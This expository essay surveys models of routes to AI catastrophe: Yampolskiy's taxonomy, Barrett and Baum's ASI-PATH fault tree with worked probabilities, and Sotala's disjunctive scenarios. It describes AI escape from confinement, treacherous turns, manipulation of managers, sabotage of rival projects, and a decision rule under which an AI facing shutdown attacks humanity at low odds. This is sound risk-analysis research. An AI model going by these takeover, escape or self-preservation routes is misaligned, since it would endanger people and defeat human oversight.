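Yampolskiy's matrix comes close to covering every route, because a system must become dangerous either before or after deployment, and the cause must lie either inside or outside the system. That coverage alone does not make the matrix useful, and the definitions of its four causes leave a gap. Yampolskiy warned in his conclusion that even a properly designed, benign system could be a serious risk simply because it was so intelligent and complex. Such a system fits none of the four causes, since nobody made it dangerous on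 purpose or by mistake, its surroundings did not corrupt it, and it need not have modified itself.

According to Carlson, Yampolskiy ended his taxonomy by saying that a formal proof of its completeness is important. Carlson is the only source for this, as no such statement appears in the conclusion of either the 2015 preprint or the 2016 workshop version. Such a proof could show at most that every possible route falls into some cell, which one could also ensure by turning the columns into a series of yes-or-no questions. It would not show that anyone had thought of every route within a cell, and someone trying to prevent a disaster needs to know the routes.

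Turchin and Denkenberger hoped that exhaustive taxonomies would eventually map the future, because one can properly compare the probabilities of hypotheses only after writing them all down. But they said their own list was probably missing some of the most serious risks, and they left out some ways of deliberately attacking infrastructure for fear of giving terrorists ideas. They also said they would not discuss technological unemployment, but their grid includes "AI-driven unemployment" as a step towards a world in which people lose their place to machines.

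They thought that the number of scenarios suggested there were more to come. But the number depends partly on how finely one divides them. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) pointed out that a list of AI failures "could be grown almost infinitely" by calling any program with a single "if" statement an AI and counting all its bugs. Turchin and Denkenberger described viruses that attack drones, aircraft, cars, home robots and factories, which one can count as five scenarios or as one virus with five targets. They thought that an attack on only one of these areas would not cause extinction, so the catastrophe is the combined attack.

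The overlap between lists is better evidence of how many routes are missing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. They mark one catch, release it, and count the marked fish in the next. Suppose one writer lists 40 routes, another, working separately, lists 30, and 20 routes are on both lists. The second writer has found half of the first writer's routes. If the second list also contains half of all routes, the total is 60, and the two writers have missed 10. The method fails when one writer has read the other's list, because copying increases the overlap and makes the lists look more complete than they are. Yampolskiy and Turchin did read each other, and the AI that kills people to simplify its model of the world appears again in 2018 among the "novel routes".

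One measure can block many routes, so the length of the list is also a weak reason for thinking, as Turchin and Denkenberger did, that no single solution could cover it. Carlson assigned each failure in the combined list safeguards from a set of eleven, including licences for AGI technology, identity checks and tamper-proof records. The same safeguards recurred often, and for many of the entries Carlson prescribed all eleven. For robots that replace human workers, however, Carlson found no guaranteed solution.

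Turchin and Denkenberger gave several examples of dangers that a single safety measure would not prevent. Giving a superintelligence the right goals does not stop a person from using a narrow AI as a weapon. Regulating one company does not end an arms race, and banning AI leaves the world without its help against engineered diseases. A few such exceptions show that none of these measures is sufficient, and they support that conclusion much better than the length of the list does.

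The best candidate for a single solution is a benevolent superintelligence that arrives first and prevents every later danger. Yampolskiy thought this might work but was very likely to fail, because a malevolent AI could come first or the benevolent one might not be powerful enough. Turchin and Denkenberger discussed a more modest version, a limited AI "nanny" that watches over the world, and warned that it could easily become an oppressive global dictatorship.

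## How does a fault tree describe the routes to catastrophe?

Yampolskiy's matrix and the 2018 grid sort dangers into categories, but neither shows which events would have to happen together to cause a disaster. Engineers use fault trees to show this. A fault tree has one unwanted event at the top and works down through the events and conditions that could cause it. Gates connect the layers. An AND gate means that all the events and conditions directly below it are needed to cause the event above, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough.

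Take a reactor with two cooling pumps, either of which can do the job alone. Cooling fails if both pumps break down, or if the power supply to both of them fails. Suppose, with invented figures, that each pump has a 10 percent chance of breaking down in a given year and the power supply has a 1 percent chance of failing. If these events are independent, meaning that none of them makes another more or less likely, then

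P(both pumps break down) = 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

P(cooling fails) = 1 − (1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.01) ≈ 0.02.

Engineers call a combination of events a minimal cut set if it is enough to cause the top event but would not be if any event were removed. It is the nearest thing in engineering to a route. This tree has two minimal cut sets, the breakdown of both pumps and the power failure. The calculated chance of the top event depends heavily on the pumps breaking down independently. If the same flood would disable both pumps, the chance of losing both could be as high as 10 percent, and the second pump might add almost no safety.

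Bell Laboratories developed the fault tree in 1962 to study the launch controls of the Minuteman nuclear missile. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, recall that someone on the Apollo programme calculated the chance of landing astronauts on the moon and bringing them home. The answer was so low that NASA gave up such calculations until after the Challenger accident in 1986. In 1975 a committee under Norman Rasmussen used fault trees to estimate the risk of accidents at American reactors, and critics disputed its assumptions and arithmetic for years. The nuclear industry took up the approach after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The American nuclear regulator published a manual by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), which became the standard guide well beyond nuclear power.

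An influence diagram shows what affects what. For example, an arrow from inspections to pump breakdowns means that inspections change the probability of a breakdown. Some nodes in the diagram represent chance events and others represent decisions. When attached to a fault tree, the diagram shows where people could intervene and which event each intervention would make less likely.

### The top of the tree

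*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) combines the two kinds of diagram in a model called ASI-PATH. The model traces the standard story from the building of a "seed AI", an AI able to start recursive self-improvement, to a major global catastrophe. Barrett and Baum took its structure from the existing literature, above all Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy, so the tree organizes earlier claims and is not independent evidence for them.

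The top event in the fault tree is the catastrophe. The two conditions beneath it are that a superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage and that its actions are unsafe. Each of these depends on three further conditions.

| Branch | Condition | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive advantage | Takeoff to superintelligence is possible | Physics, or the limits of human ability, rule it out |
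| Decisive advantage | Someone builds a seed AI | Every project fails or stops |
| Decisive advantage | Containment fails | People halt the takeoff, or keep the superintelligence from gaining the advantage |
| Unsafe actions | People fail to make the AI's goals safe | Its designers succeed |
| Unsafe actions | The AI does not make its own goals safe | A sufficiently intelligent mind becomes cooperative by itself |
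| Unsafe actions | Nothing deters the AI | Another agent convinces it that causing a catastrophe is against its interests |

AND gates join all of them, so all six conditions must hold. If they are independent, the probability of catastrophe is their product:

P = P1 × P2 × P3 × P4 × P5 × P6.

At its top level, the ASI-PATH tree is the chain that critics of the standard story had complained about. The alternative routes appear only lower down, as different ways of meeting a single condition.

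### The branches below

For the second condition, Barrett and Baum listed seven ways to get a seed AI, including a final "other" entry. The seed AI could be either of two kinds of AGI, one of which emerges from a network such as the internet. It could be a specialist, worse than people at most things but very good at programming and AI research. It could copy some of the brain's workings, or have some other new design. It could also emulate a whole human brain, which requires three steps: scanning a brain, translating the scan into a digital model, and running the model. Because all three are necessary, this branch has an AND gate beneath an OR gate.

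Containment covers anything that keeps the AI from a decisive advantage, and it has two stages. The first is limiting takeoff, so that the AI can't improve itself enough to gain that advantage. This can fail in six ways, because the takeoff can be hard or soft, and either kind can come from more hardware, faster hardware or better software. The second is confining the AI once it is superintelligent, which can fail because nobody tried or because the AI escaped.

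Barrett and Baum were inconsistent about how these stages combine. They first wrote that containment fails if the takeoff limits fail *or* if the superintelligence escapes containment, but their next sentence requires both a takeoff *and* a failure to contain the result. Their definition supports the "and", because a successful limit on takeoff leaves no superintelligence to contain. If each stage had an even chance of failing, containment would fail a quarter of the time if both failures were required and three-quarters of the time if either were enough.

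With the "and", the tree has 6 × 2 = 12 ways for containment to fail and 7 × 12 = 84 ways to combine a containment failure with a seed AI. Each of the 84 also requires the other four conditions to hold.

The branch for human attempts to make the goals safe is the largest. Barrett and Baum distinguished three lines of attempt. Some researchers wanted a mathematical proof before launch that the AI's goals would be safe, for instance that they would stay the same as it improved itself. Others, Goertzel among them, wanted people to train the AI during its takeoff with rewards and punishments, much as parents bring up a child. The third line covers anything else. Each can fail in five ways:

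- nobody makes the attempt;
- the theory is wrong, so that the goal itself turns out to be unsafe;
- the implementation is faulty, through a coding error or a hardware glitch;
- an adversary interferes, such as a rogue team member, a rival project or another AI;
- something else goes wrong.

Each of these failures can occur before or during takeoff, which gives 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 entries at the bottom of the tree. Yudkowsky's philosophical and technical failures are the second and third types, and Yampolskiy's saboteurs and hackers come under the fourth. Any one of the ten entries in a line of attempt makes that line fail. Presumably all three lines must fail for the AI's goals to be unsafe, since one successful method is enough to make them safe.

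The "other" entries make the tree complete on paper, but nobody can estimate the probability of a failure that nobody has described.

### A worked example and the "AND/OR?" gates

Barrett and Baum also drew a second version of the goal-safety branch, which groups safety measures by type. One group contains measures that designers build into the seed AI before launch, and the other contains measures that people take during takeoff. Barrett and Baum could not tell which gate should join the two groups, so they labelled it "AND/OR?".

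The gate is AND if either group of measures can make the goals safe by itself, because both must then fail before the goals are unsafe. This would be the case if good design before launch made later training unnecessary. If safety needs both groups, the failure of either makes the goals unsafe, and the gate is OR. For example, training during takeoff might work only on an AI whose designers had made it open to correction.

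Invented numbers show how much depends on this. Let the five conditions other than human goal safety have these probabilities:

| Condition | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| Takeoff to superintelligence is possible | 0.9 |
| Someone builds a seed AI | 0.6 |
| Containment fails | 0.7 |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.8 |
| Nothing deters the AI | 0.95 |

Their product is about 0.287. Let each group of safety measures fail with probability 0.5, and assume that all these events are independent. Then

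AND: 0.287 × (0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.07

OR: 0.287 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.22.

Catastrophe is three times as likely in the second case, though every measure is as reliable as before. Barrett and Baum suggested assigning a probability to each version of the tree. Someone who thought the two equally likely would put the risk at about 14 percent.

A second "AND/OR?" gate joins the measures that designers build in before launch. There are four: safe goals, stable goals, openness to training, and anything else. Perhaps any one of them is enough, or perhaps an AI needs them all, since safe goals may be useless if they change during takeoff. If each of the four fails with probability 0.5, the measures taken during takeoff still fail with probability 0.5, and the other five conditions stay the same, the two gates together give four answers:

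| Measures before launch | Before launch and during takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the four is enough | Either group is enough | 0.9% |
| All four are necessary | Either group is enough | 13% |
| Any one of the four is enough | Both groups are necessary | 15% |
| All four are necessary | Both groups are necessary | 28% |

The highest answer is about 31 times the lowest.

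Adding ways to meet one condition has a limited effect, because the other conditions must still be met. If someone found so many ways to build a seed AI that the probability of success rose from 0.6 to 1, the probability of catastrophe in the first calculation would rise only from 7 percent to 12 percent.

All these figures assume independence, which Barrett and Baum's own account gives reason to doubt. A hard takeoff would make containment harder and also rule out training the AI during takeoff, one of the three ways to make its goals safe. They also noted that building a seed AI earlier could make the takeoff slower and easier to contain, but would leave less time to work out safe goals. The chain of six conditions doesn't need the assumption if each condition's probability is calculated given the ones before it. Dependence between alternatives can greatly change the result. If the two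 groups of safety measures always failed together, the result would be 14 percent whether an AND gate or an OR gate joined them.

### What Barrett and Baum left out

ASI-PATH covers only a superintelligence that arises through recursive self-improvement. It leaves out weaker AIs that do enormous damage, such as Turchin and Denkenberger's young AI or their narrow AI viruses. People who want to use an AI for harm appear only as adversaries who might corrupt its goals, so the tree doesn't cover a terrorist who designs a germ with the help of an obedient AI.

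The fault tree also omits the gradual handover of control, partly because of how Barrett and Baum defined catastrophe. They assumed, without endorsing the view, that humanity's loss of control over its own future is not in itself a catastrophe. A world in which machines take over every decision and treat people well therefore does not count. Barrett and Baum acknowledged that others would disagree. Sotala later extended the model to cover some of the missing routes.

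Barrett and Baum left numbers out of the tree because many of the quantities were highly uncertain, and estimating them rigorously would have taken far more research. They thought the diagram was useful anyway because it shows which events to watch for and where the main uncertainties are. The "AND/OR?" gates, for example, identify a question that researchers could study without guessing any probabilities. They did want numbers eventually, and thought that uncertainty called for careful estimates rather than none.

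### Two experts in one tree

A year later, *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) put the first numbers into the tree to compare Bostrom with Goertzel, the critic of the "Scary Idea". For convenience, it set the probabilities of three of the six conditions to 1: that takeoff is possible, that someone builds a seed AI, and that nothing deters the AI. The other three conditions each matched a point on which the two men disagreed.

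Bostrom expected a treacherous turn, which would make it hard for people to notice in time that an AI needed containing. Goertzel thought that a half-clever AI could not keep up a "web of lies" and would give itself away first, which Baum and colleagues named the sordid stumble. Bostrom thought it very difficult to give an AI human values, while Goertzel thought it only somewhat harder than teaching it other complex things. Bostrom also expected an AI to protect its goals from change. Goertzel suggested that very intelligent minds might converge on the same values, though perhaps not ones that people would like.

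| Condition | On Bostrom's view | On Goertzel's view | Weight on Bostrom's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| People fail to make the goals safe | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| All three | 0.51 | 0.10 | |

Neither Bostrom nor Goertzel supplied these probabilities. Baum and colleagues estimated them from the two men's arguments and chose the weights according to how convincing they found each argument. They sided with Goertzel on the first two points and with Bostrom on the third. For each condition they took the weighted average of the two probabilities. For containment, a tenth of 0.6 plus nine tenths of 0.5 makes 0.51. The other two averages are 0.55 and 0.905, and the result was

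P = 0.51 × 0.55 × 0.905 ≈ 0.25.

Equal weights gave 0.26. The two results are close only because the larger weight on Bostrom for the first two conditions happens to cancel out the smaller weight on the third. The method also assumes that being right about one condition has no bearing on being right about the others. If instead there were an even chance that Bostrom was right about everything or that Goertzel was, the answer would be the average of 0.51 and 0.10, or about 0.31.

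Baum and colleagues raised most of the objections themselves. They had set three probabilities to 1 without justification, and they thought the creation of a seed AI was far from certain. If its probability were one in ten, their 25 percent would become 2.5 percent. Both experts could be wrong, and allowing for other views could put the overall probability almost anywhere between 0 and 1. Several estimates might be off by orders of magnitude. Their case for the sordid stumble also relied partly on the AI systems of 2017, which could recognise faces but came nowhere near outwitting people, and such evidence goes out of date.

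They argued that even Goertzel's 10 percent would be high enough to justify extensive regulation. That follows only if one accepts the 10 percent, which depends on the same three unexplained figures.

They also use the tree to show how one precaution can affect several conditions, which does not require reliable totals. Confining an AI makes containment less likely to fail, but an AI that meets few people may learn less about what they value, which makes it harder to give it safe goals. Bostrom favoured isolation and Goertzel favoured contact, and the tree shows that they were attending to different conditions. Suppose, to use invented figures, that confinement cuts the chance of containment failure from 0.6 to 0.4 but raises the chance of unsafe goals from 0.5 to 0.8. The product of the two rises from 0.30 to 0.32, so the precaution slightly increases the risk.

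### Pathway models after 2017

In 2021 the Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project published diagrams showing how the disputed claims about advanced AI depend on one another. Later work moved towards covering more kinds of risk and making quantitative estimates.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) has flowcharts for six dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental harm and conflict between states. It therefore covers misuse and gradual loss of control, two of the dangers that ASI-PATH omits. In the gradual case, capable AI spreads through the economy and displaces workers until people cannot afford what they need to survive. Chin thought it would be hard to intervene early on this route because most people want the capable AI that starts it.

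For sudden loss of control, Chin had to use a fictional story in which a superintelligence creates bioweapons and builds drones. Chin noted that those who argue for this danger typically treat catastrophe as the default result of superintelligence and do not describe the physical steps. The same complaint applies to ASI-PATH, which stops at "unsafe actions" and has no branches for what the AI would do. Chin described only one scenario for each danger and gave no probabilities, so the flowcharts cannot show which danger is greater.

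The numerical work concentrated on misuse, where some evidence exists. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two approaches. In the first, which Malcolm Murray and colleagues proposed in 2025, modellers choose a representative scenario and estimate how often someone attempts it, how likely the attempt is to succeed at each step, and how much damage it does. They set a baseline from past incidents and ask experts how much an AI system with a given benchmark score would raise each figure. Then they run the calculation many times with values drawn from the experts' ranges, which gives a range of possible losses. A companion paper applied this method to cyberattacks and found that AI increased the risk in every type of attack. Some attacks became possible for less skilled people, and others became more frequent.

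The second approach uses a Bayesian network, which is an influence diagram without the decisions. The network is meant to estimate the probability that an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a line that governments or companies have agreed on. Crossing the line could then trigger an audit or a pause. The network can include defences as well as attacks, and can represent events that depend on one another, which a simple product of probabilities cannot. But it cannot directly represent feedback, such as attackers and defenders responding to each other. Its tables also grow quickly, since an event with ten yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

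### What remains unsolved

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They reported no agreement on which kind of diagram suits which AI risk. If one group models a scenario with a fault tree and another models it with a Bayesian network, they may find it hard to compare their results.

Most current models still assume independence, which Jackson and colleagues think is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, so success at one step of an attack makes success at the next more likely. Replacing the assumption takes a lot of work, because n quantities have n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might be related. The six conditions of ASI-PATH have 15 pairs, and the 30 entries at the bottom of its goal-safety branch have 435. The experts therefore saw a strong case for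 small models and doubted that extra detail was worthwhile when the data were so poor.

Risk models also describe a single moment, while attackers and defenders keep changing their methods. The models cover only the scenarios that someone has thought of, so many of them probably give a lower bound on the risk. This is enough to compare two precautions but not to declare a system safe. Cybersecurity has a shared list of the steps that attackers take, but there is no such list for loss of control, and no past cases to build one from.

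Experts who understand both AI and, say, biological weapons are rare. Some modellers have asked language models to stand in for them, with promising results in some tests. Jackson and colleagues point out that it is circular to have AI systems estimate the danger from AI systems, a problem that may get worse as the systems get better at recognising when they are being evaluated.

The hardest problem is checking the results. Insurers can test a flood model against past floods, but the catastrophes in these models have not happened, and the models are meant to prevent them. The workshop's partial remedies were to test single steps in controlled trials, such as measuring how much an AI system helps novice hackers, and to vary uncertain inputs to see how much the results change.

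Jackson and colleagues also recommend keeping several models with different structures, as climate scientists do. Models that disagree about the size of a risk may still agree about which precaution is best, but the invented example above shows that they can disagree about that too. Suppose a government can either halve the chance that one of the two groups of safety measures fails, or cut the chance of containment failure from 0.7 to 0.5. If the gate is AND, the first option is better because it reduces the chance of catastrophe from 7 percent to 3.6 percent, while the second reduces it to 5.1 percent. If the gate is OR, the second option is better because it reduces the chance from 22 percent to 15 percent, while the first reduces it to 18 percent.

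## How did Sotala argue that AI catastrophe has many separate routes?

Barrett and Baum joined the six top conditions of their fault tree with AND gates and put the alternatives lower in the tree. Sotala worked on the alternatives for most of the 2010s, in a short conference paper, three blog posts and a book chapter.

In the 2010 paper he examined one step of the standard story, in which an AI of roughly human ability becomes one that people cannot control. He listed four kinds of advantage that could make this happen, the first of which was hardware. He used an estimate that the brain performs about 10¹¹ operations per second. Computers able to simulate a brain in full biological detail, at 10¹⁸ operations per second or more, would probably cost $1 million at some point between 2019 and 2044. Most of that detail seemed wasteful to him, and if researchers found a more efficient way to do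 the same thinking, an AI might suddenly get through twenty-five years of thought in about eight seconds.

That is a speed-up of about 100 million times, which fits a computer performing 10¹⁹ operations per second. The speed-up depends heavily on the estimate of how many operations the brain performs. If the brain performs a thousand times as many, the eight seconds become more than two hours. Sotala also noted that computers were gaining power mainly by doing many things in parallel, which does not speed up every task.

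An AI could also rewrite its own reasoning to remove the biases that lead people into bad investments, and each improvement might help it find the next. It could copy itself, and the copies might work together more like parts of one brain than like colleagues. The copies would need computers, which the AI could buy or hijack. Estimates of the size of botnets (networks of hijacked computers) ranged from a few thousand machines to 350,000. People would also be bad at predicting an AI with a different design, because they understand other minds by assuming that those minds resemble their own.

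All four advantages support the same step. The only reason Sotala gave for the AI to do harm was that it might need resources that people use. He did not discuss how it might escape confinement.

### One post for each link

In 2016 Sotala applied the same method to other steps toward catastrophe, taking much of the material from his survey with Yampolskiy. In the first post, he described four ways for an AI to gain a decisive advantage: a hardware overhang, a speed explosion, an intelligence explosion and a gradual transfer of power. In the second, he described how a confined AI could come to act freely. It might escape, people might release it, or it might stay confined while people followed all its advice. In the third, *AI risk model* (Sotala, 2016), he drew a flowchart of what would decide whether there is one AI or many, and invited readers to attack its assumptions.

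His claim that any one pathway could be sufficient holds only within a single post. An AI that escapes but never becomes powerful does no great harm, and a brilliant AI that nobody releases or listens to does none either. Put together, the first two posts have this form:

(overhang or speed or intelligence or gradual transfer) and (escape or release or control from confinement).

Ruling out one entry does little to weaken the argument, because the others in the same bracket remain, but ruling out every entry in a bracket defeats it.

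### The capability claim and the value claim

Sotala's 2019 chapter, translated into Polish as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI* (Sotala, 2024), brought these pieces together. He started from the "security mindset", the habit of asking how a determined attacker could break a working system. He thought AI safety needed the same habit, because a plausible idea for making things go well does not make a system safe.

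He split the usual argument for AI risk into two claims. According to the capability claim, an AI could become capable enough to do serious damage to human well-being. According to the value claim, an AI could act on values that conflict with humanity's and do great damage as a result. These match the two conditions directly below the catastrophe in Barrett and Baum's tree, and the argument needs both:

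P(catastrophe) = P(capability) × P(harmful values given capability).

In the chapter, Sotala broke only the capability claim into alternatives and referred readers to Barrett and Baum for the value claim. He also left out the case of an AI that means to cooperate but causes a disaster by accident.

Someone who thinks it will be easy to give AIs safe goals can accept every route in Sotala's chapter and still think the risk is small. If the chance that an AI has harmful values is 5 percent, then the risk from these routes is at most 5 percent, however many ways there are for an AI to become powerful.

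### Why ten million deaths is enough

Sotala thought that Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, which is enough for complete world domination, was an unnecessarily strong requirement for catastrophe. He imagined an AI that destroys most of humanity in an attack and is itself destroyed. This would be a catastrophe, even though the AI never dominated the world and so had no decisive advantage.

Sotala's concept of a "major strategic advantage" covers such cases because it requires only enough power to pose a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of ten million deaths or more. Ten million was a little over one in a thousand people alive at the time.

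Sotala understood why others studied only AI capable of world domination. This assumption is cautious, since people who could cope with such an AI could most likely cope with a weaker one. But he argued that if a decisive advantage turned out to be very unlikely, readers might dismiss most of the work on AI safety. Some defences might also prevent a takeover without preventing mass deaths. Keeping an AI away from military command systems, for example, would do little against an engineered virus.

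Any AI with a decisive advantage, meaning it could dominate the world, would also have a major advantage, meaning it could do catastrophic damage. A major advantage must therefore be at least as likely as a decisive one. Sotala thought it was much more likely, but he did not estimate the probability of either.

The lower threshold also makes the conclusion weaker. Humanity could recover from ten million deaths, while the standard story is about extinction or a permanent loss of control. Sotala connected the two through "global turbulence", in which a disaster has shaken institutions and made cooperation and long-term planning harder. Another AI project might then fail even more badly. But this adds a step, so the argument for extinction again requires several events to all happen.

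A reader on LessWrong asked what precautions would work against an AI with only a major advantage. Sotala suggested that regulation might help if many companies were using early AGIs in their daily business. He added that this assumed one specific scenario and that the details would matter even then.

### Nine sources of capability

Three of the chapter's nine sources of capability are forms of individual takeoff, in which a single AI comes to dominate humanity.

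In a hardware overhang, computers become powerful enough to run a human-level mind before anyone knows how to program one. When someone finds the algorithm, there are already enough cheap machines to run thousands or millions of copies. Sotala thought this could happen even if the first AGI needed a great deal of hardware, because later versions might need much less. He cited a program that learned to play Atari games on specialised graphics chips in 2015. A year later, another method got better results on an ordinary processor with less training time.

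In a speed explosion, AIs design faster and faster computers for themselves. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first AI needs two years to design a chip on which it runs twice as fast. The next design then takes one year and the one after that six months, and the total never exceeds four years:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4.

Physical limits would eventually stop a speed explosion, and it would be much slower if people had to make each chip. If manufacturing takes six months however fast the AI thinks, ten generations take nine years. Sotala therefore thought a rapid speed explosion would need largely automated factories. Good security might stop an AI from hacking into them, but would not help if the AI ran them legitimately or could afford to order chips.

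The third form of individual takeoff is I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. Sotala accepted that the difficulty of predicting the future limits how useful extra intelligence can be. Weather forecasters, for instance, have far too few observations for everything that can vary. But he did not think an AI would need a perfect plan from the start. Expert game players cannot calculate a winning strategy from the first move, yet they beat novices by responding better to whatever happens. This is a good reason to think that unpredictability would not cancel the AI's advantage, but it does not establish how large the advantage would be against opponents who begin with control of all the armies and power stations.

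Each of the three can lead to the others. A smarter AI might find more efficient algorithms, which would let more copies run on the same machines or let each copy run faster.

In a collective takeoff, many AIs that could not dominate alone trade with one another until they outgrow the human economy. In a gradual shift of power, people hand one task after another to AIs until the AIs control much of society.

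The other four sources are "crucial capabilities". An AI could be dangerous if its skill in one important field were enough to overcome existing defences, however poor it was at everything else. Sotala named biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation, and added "something else" for capabilities nobody had thought of. He suggested imagining a "dumb" AGI that had only the skills needed to take over the world. He used this to answer the objection that no machine would be superior in all the dimensions of intelligence, arguing that it would need to be superior only in those that matter for a takeover.

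The skill an AI would need to cause a catastrophe depends on the defences against it. Better vaccines, for example, would make a biological attack harder even if the AI's abilities stayed the same.

Sotala argued that mass killing does not require superhuman ability, because people already had the means to do it. American and Russian nuclear weapons could probably kill most of humanity, and the Soviet Union had been able to produce 90 to 100 tons of modified smallpox virus a year. He thought the values of the people in charge of these weapons had prevented such a disaster.

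His evidence for the other two capabilities is weaker. The 2017 WannaCry ransomware infected more than 230,000 computers in over 150 countries and disrupted health services, but he knew of no cyberattack that had directly caused a death. For social manipulation, he cited a program that judged people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" more accurately than their friends did. He also mentioned press reports that targeted marketing had influenced the 2016 American election, but noted that others disputed them.

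The nuclear and smallpox arsenals are better evidence of what states can do than of what an AI could do alone. Human intelligence was enough to build them, but only with factories, laboratories and thousands of workers. An AI would have to acquire such resources or gain influence over someone who had them. Sotala thought manipulating a single head of state might be enough.

### When would an AI turn hostile?

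In the standard story, the AI waits until it can win. An AI with only a major advantage would take a risk by acting, so Sotala had to ask when it would act anyway. The answer depends on the AI's goals, so the value claim matters here too.

Sotala took his rule from Shulman (2010), *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*. Steve Omohundro had argued that AIs with almost any goal would try to survive and gain resources, since both would help them achieve it. Shulman thought these drives were less threatening in AIs that could not be confident of beating humanity, because a weaker AI is less likely to win and also has less reason to prefer conflict to cooperation.

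Let P be the AI's own estimate of its chance of success, and let U be how much it values each outcome, judged by its own goals. A rational AI attacks if

P × U(success) + (1 − P) × U(failure) > U(cooperation).

Rearranging gives the chance of success above which it attacks:

P > (U(cooperation) − U(failure)) ÷ (U(success) − U(failure)).

Suppose that a successful attack is worth 100 to the AI, a failed attack 0 and continued cooperation 20. At a 20 percent chance of success, an attack is worth 0.2 × 100 = 20, the same as cooperation, so the AI attacks if its chance of success is above 20 percent. The table changes one of these invented values at a time.

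| Situation | Success | Failure | Cooperation | Attacks above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 0 | 20 | 20% |
| The AI expects people to shut it down | 100 | 0 | 5 | 5% |
| A rival AI has a 60% chance of taking over first, leaving it nothing | 100 | 0 | 8 | 8% |
| Retaliation would destroy things it values | 100 | −50 | 20 | 47% |
| Cooperation already gives it most of what it wants | 100 | 0 | 90 | 90% |

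An AI that expects to be shut down has little to lose, so it will accept a one-in-twenty chance of winning. People who shut down every AI they suspect could therefore provoke the attack they fear, if the AI has time to act. The last row is close to Shulman's advice. He suggested that if nobody can make AIs reliably safe, people should build ones whose demands they can easily meet. He also suggested making credible commitments that would narrow the gap between what an AI gains by cooperating and what it gains by winning.

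Sotala listed the factors that would make an AI more or less likely to attack. Most of them change one of the four quantities in the rule.

| Quantity | Makes an attack more likely | Makes an attack less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | The AI thinks it would probably win | The AI thinks it would probably lose |
| Value of success | Its goals take no account of living people; it can spare the infrastructure it needs, rebuild it, or manage without human workers | Its goals include the welfare of living people; it has only weapons of mass destruction |
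| Value of failure | It can hide; allies or a powerful organisation protect it from retaliation | It cannot hide or move; it would lose its allies or its organisation |
| Value of cooperation | People are about to destroy it; another AI may gain a decisive advantage first | Its goals are modest or easy to satisfy |

An AI's concern for living people is only a partial safeguard. Sotala warned that an AI that merely avoided killing might still capture people. An AI might also use threats and extortion to get more resources without trying to take over the world, especially if it thought nobody could trace it, or if stronger AIs were already causing so much trouble that nobody would find it worthwhile to retaliate.

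Sotala argued that an AI, like a person, could be rational in some respects and irrational in others, so it might attack when that was against its own interests or hold back when attacking would serve them. It might also have a rational motive for seeming irrational, since threats don't work against someone who ignores them. He concluded that nobody could rely on an AI's self-interest to keep it peaceful.

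The rule also uses the AI's own estimate of P, which may be wrong. An AI with a 2 percent chance of winning might believe its chance is 30 percent, attack, and kill millions of people before it loses. Sotala's lower threshold for catastrophe matters most here, because a failed takeover can still count as a catastrophe.

### The summary table and the four scenarios

Sotala summarised the chapter under five headings.

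| Heading | Entries |
|---|---|
| Level of advantage | Decisive; major |
| Capability at which the AI stops cooperating | Anywhere from very low to very high |
| Source of capability | Hardware overhang; speed explosion; intelligence explosion; collective takeoff; biological warfare; cyberwarfare; social manipulation; some other crucial capability; gradual shift of power |
| Way to autonomy | Escape by manipulating people; escape through a technical weakness; release for economic or competitive reasons, for criminal or terrorist reasons, for ethical or philosophical reasons, or in desperation; release through confidence that the AI is too weak to be dangerous, or that its values are safe; confined but in control |
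| Number of AIs | One; several |

He then picked an entry from each heading to make a story, and did this four times.

| Scenario | Entries | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The classic takeover | Decisive advantage, high threshold, intelligence explosion, escape, one AI | An AI improves itself, escapes to the internet, secretly gathers resources and strikes |
| The gradual takeover | Major advantage, high threshold, gradual shift of power, release for economic reasons, several AIs | Companies and governments hand over tasks until they depend on AIs that make all the decisions |
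| The wars of the desperate AIs | Major advantage, low threshold, crucial capabilities, escape, several AIs | Weak AIs attack despite poor odds, because each fears that a stronger one will win |
| Is humanity feeling lucky? | Decisive advantage, high threshold, crucial capabilities, confined but in control, one AI | Google follows the advice of a strategy AI, which sabotages rival projects until Google dominates the world |

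Like the AI with a rival in the worked example, the desperate AIs gain little from cooperating because somebody else is likely to win. In the Google story, nobody lets the AI out. Sotala described managers who make increasingly questionable decisions at its suggestion, while its code, which is hard to understand, quietly damages other companies' AIs. The desperate AIs resemble the classic takeover only in that they escape. The Google story differs from the classic takeover in how the AI gets its capability and its autonomy. Both stories support his complaint that people had been thinking about only one scenario.

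Leaving out the capability threshold, which is a scale, the entries give

9 sources × 9 ways to autonomy × 2 levels × 2 numbers of AIs = 324 combinations.

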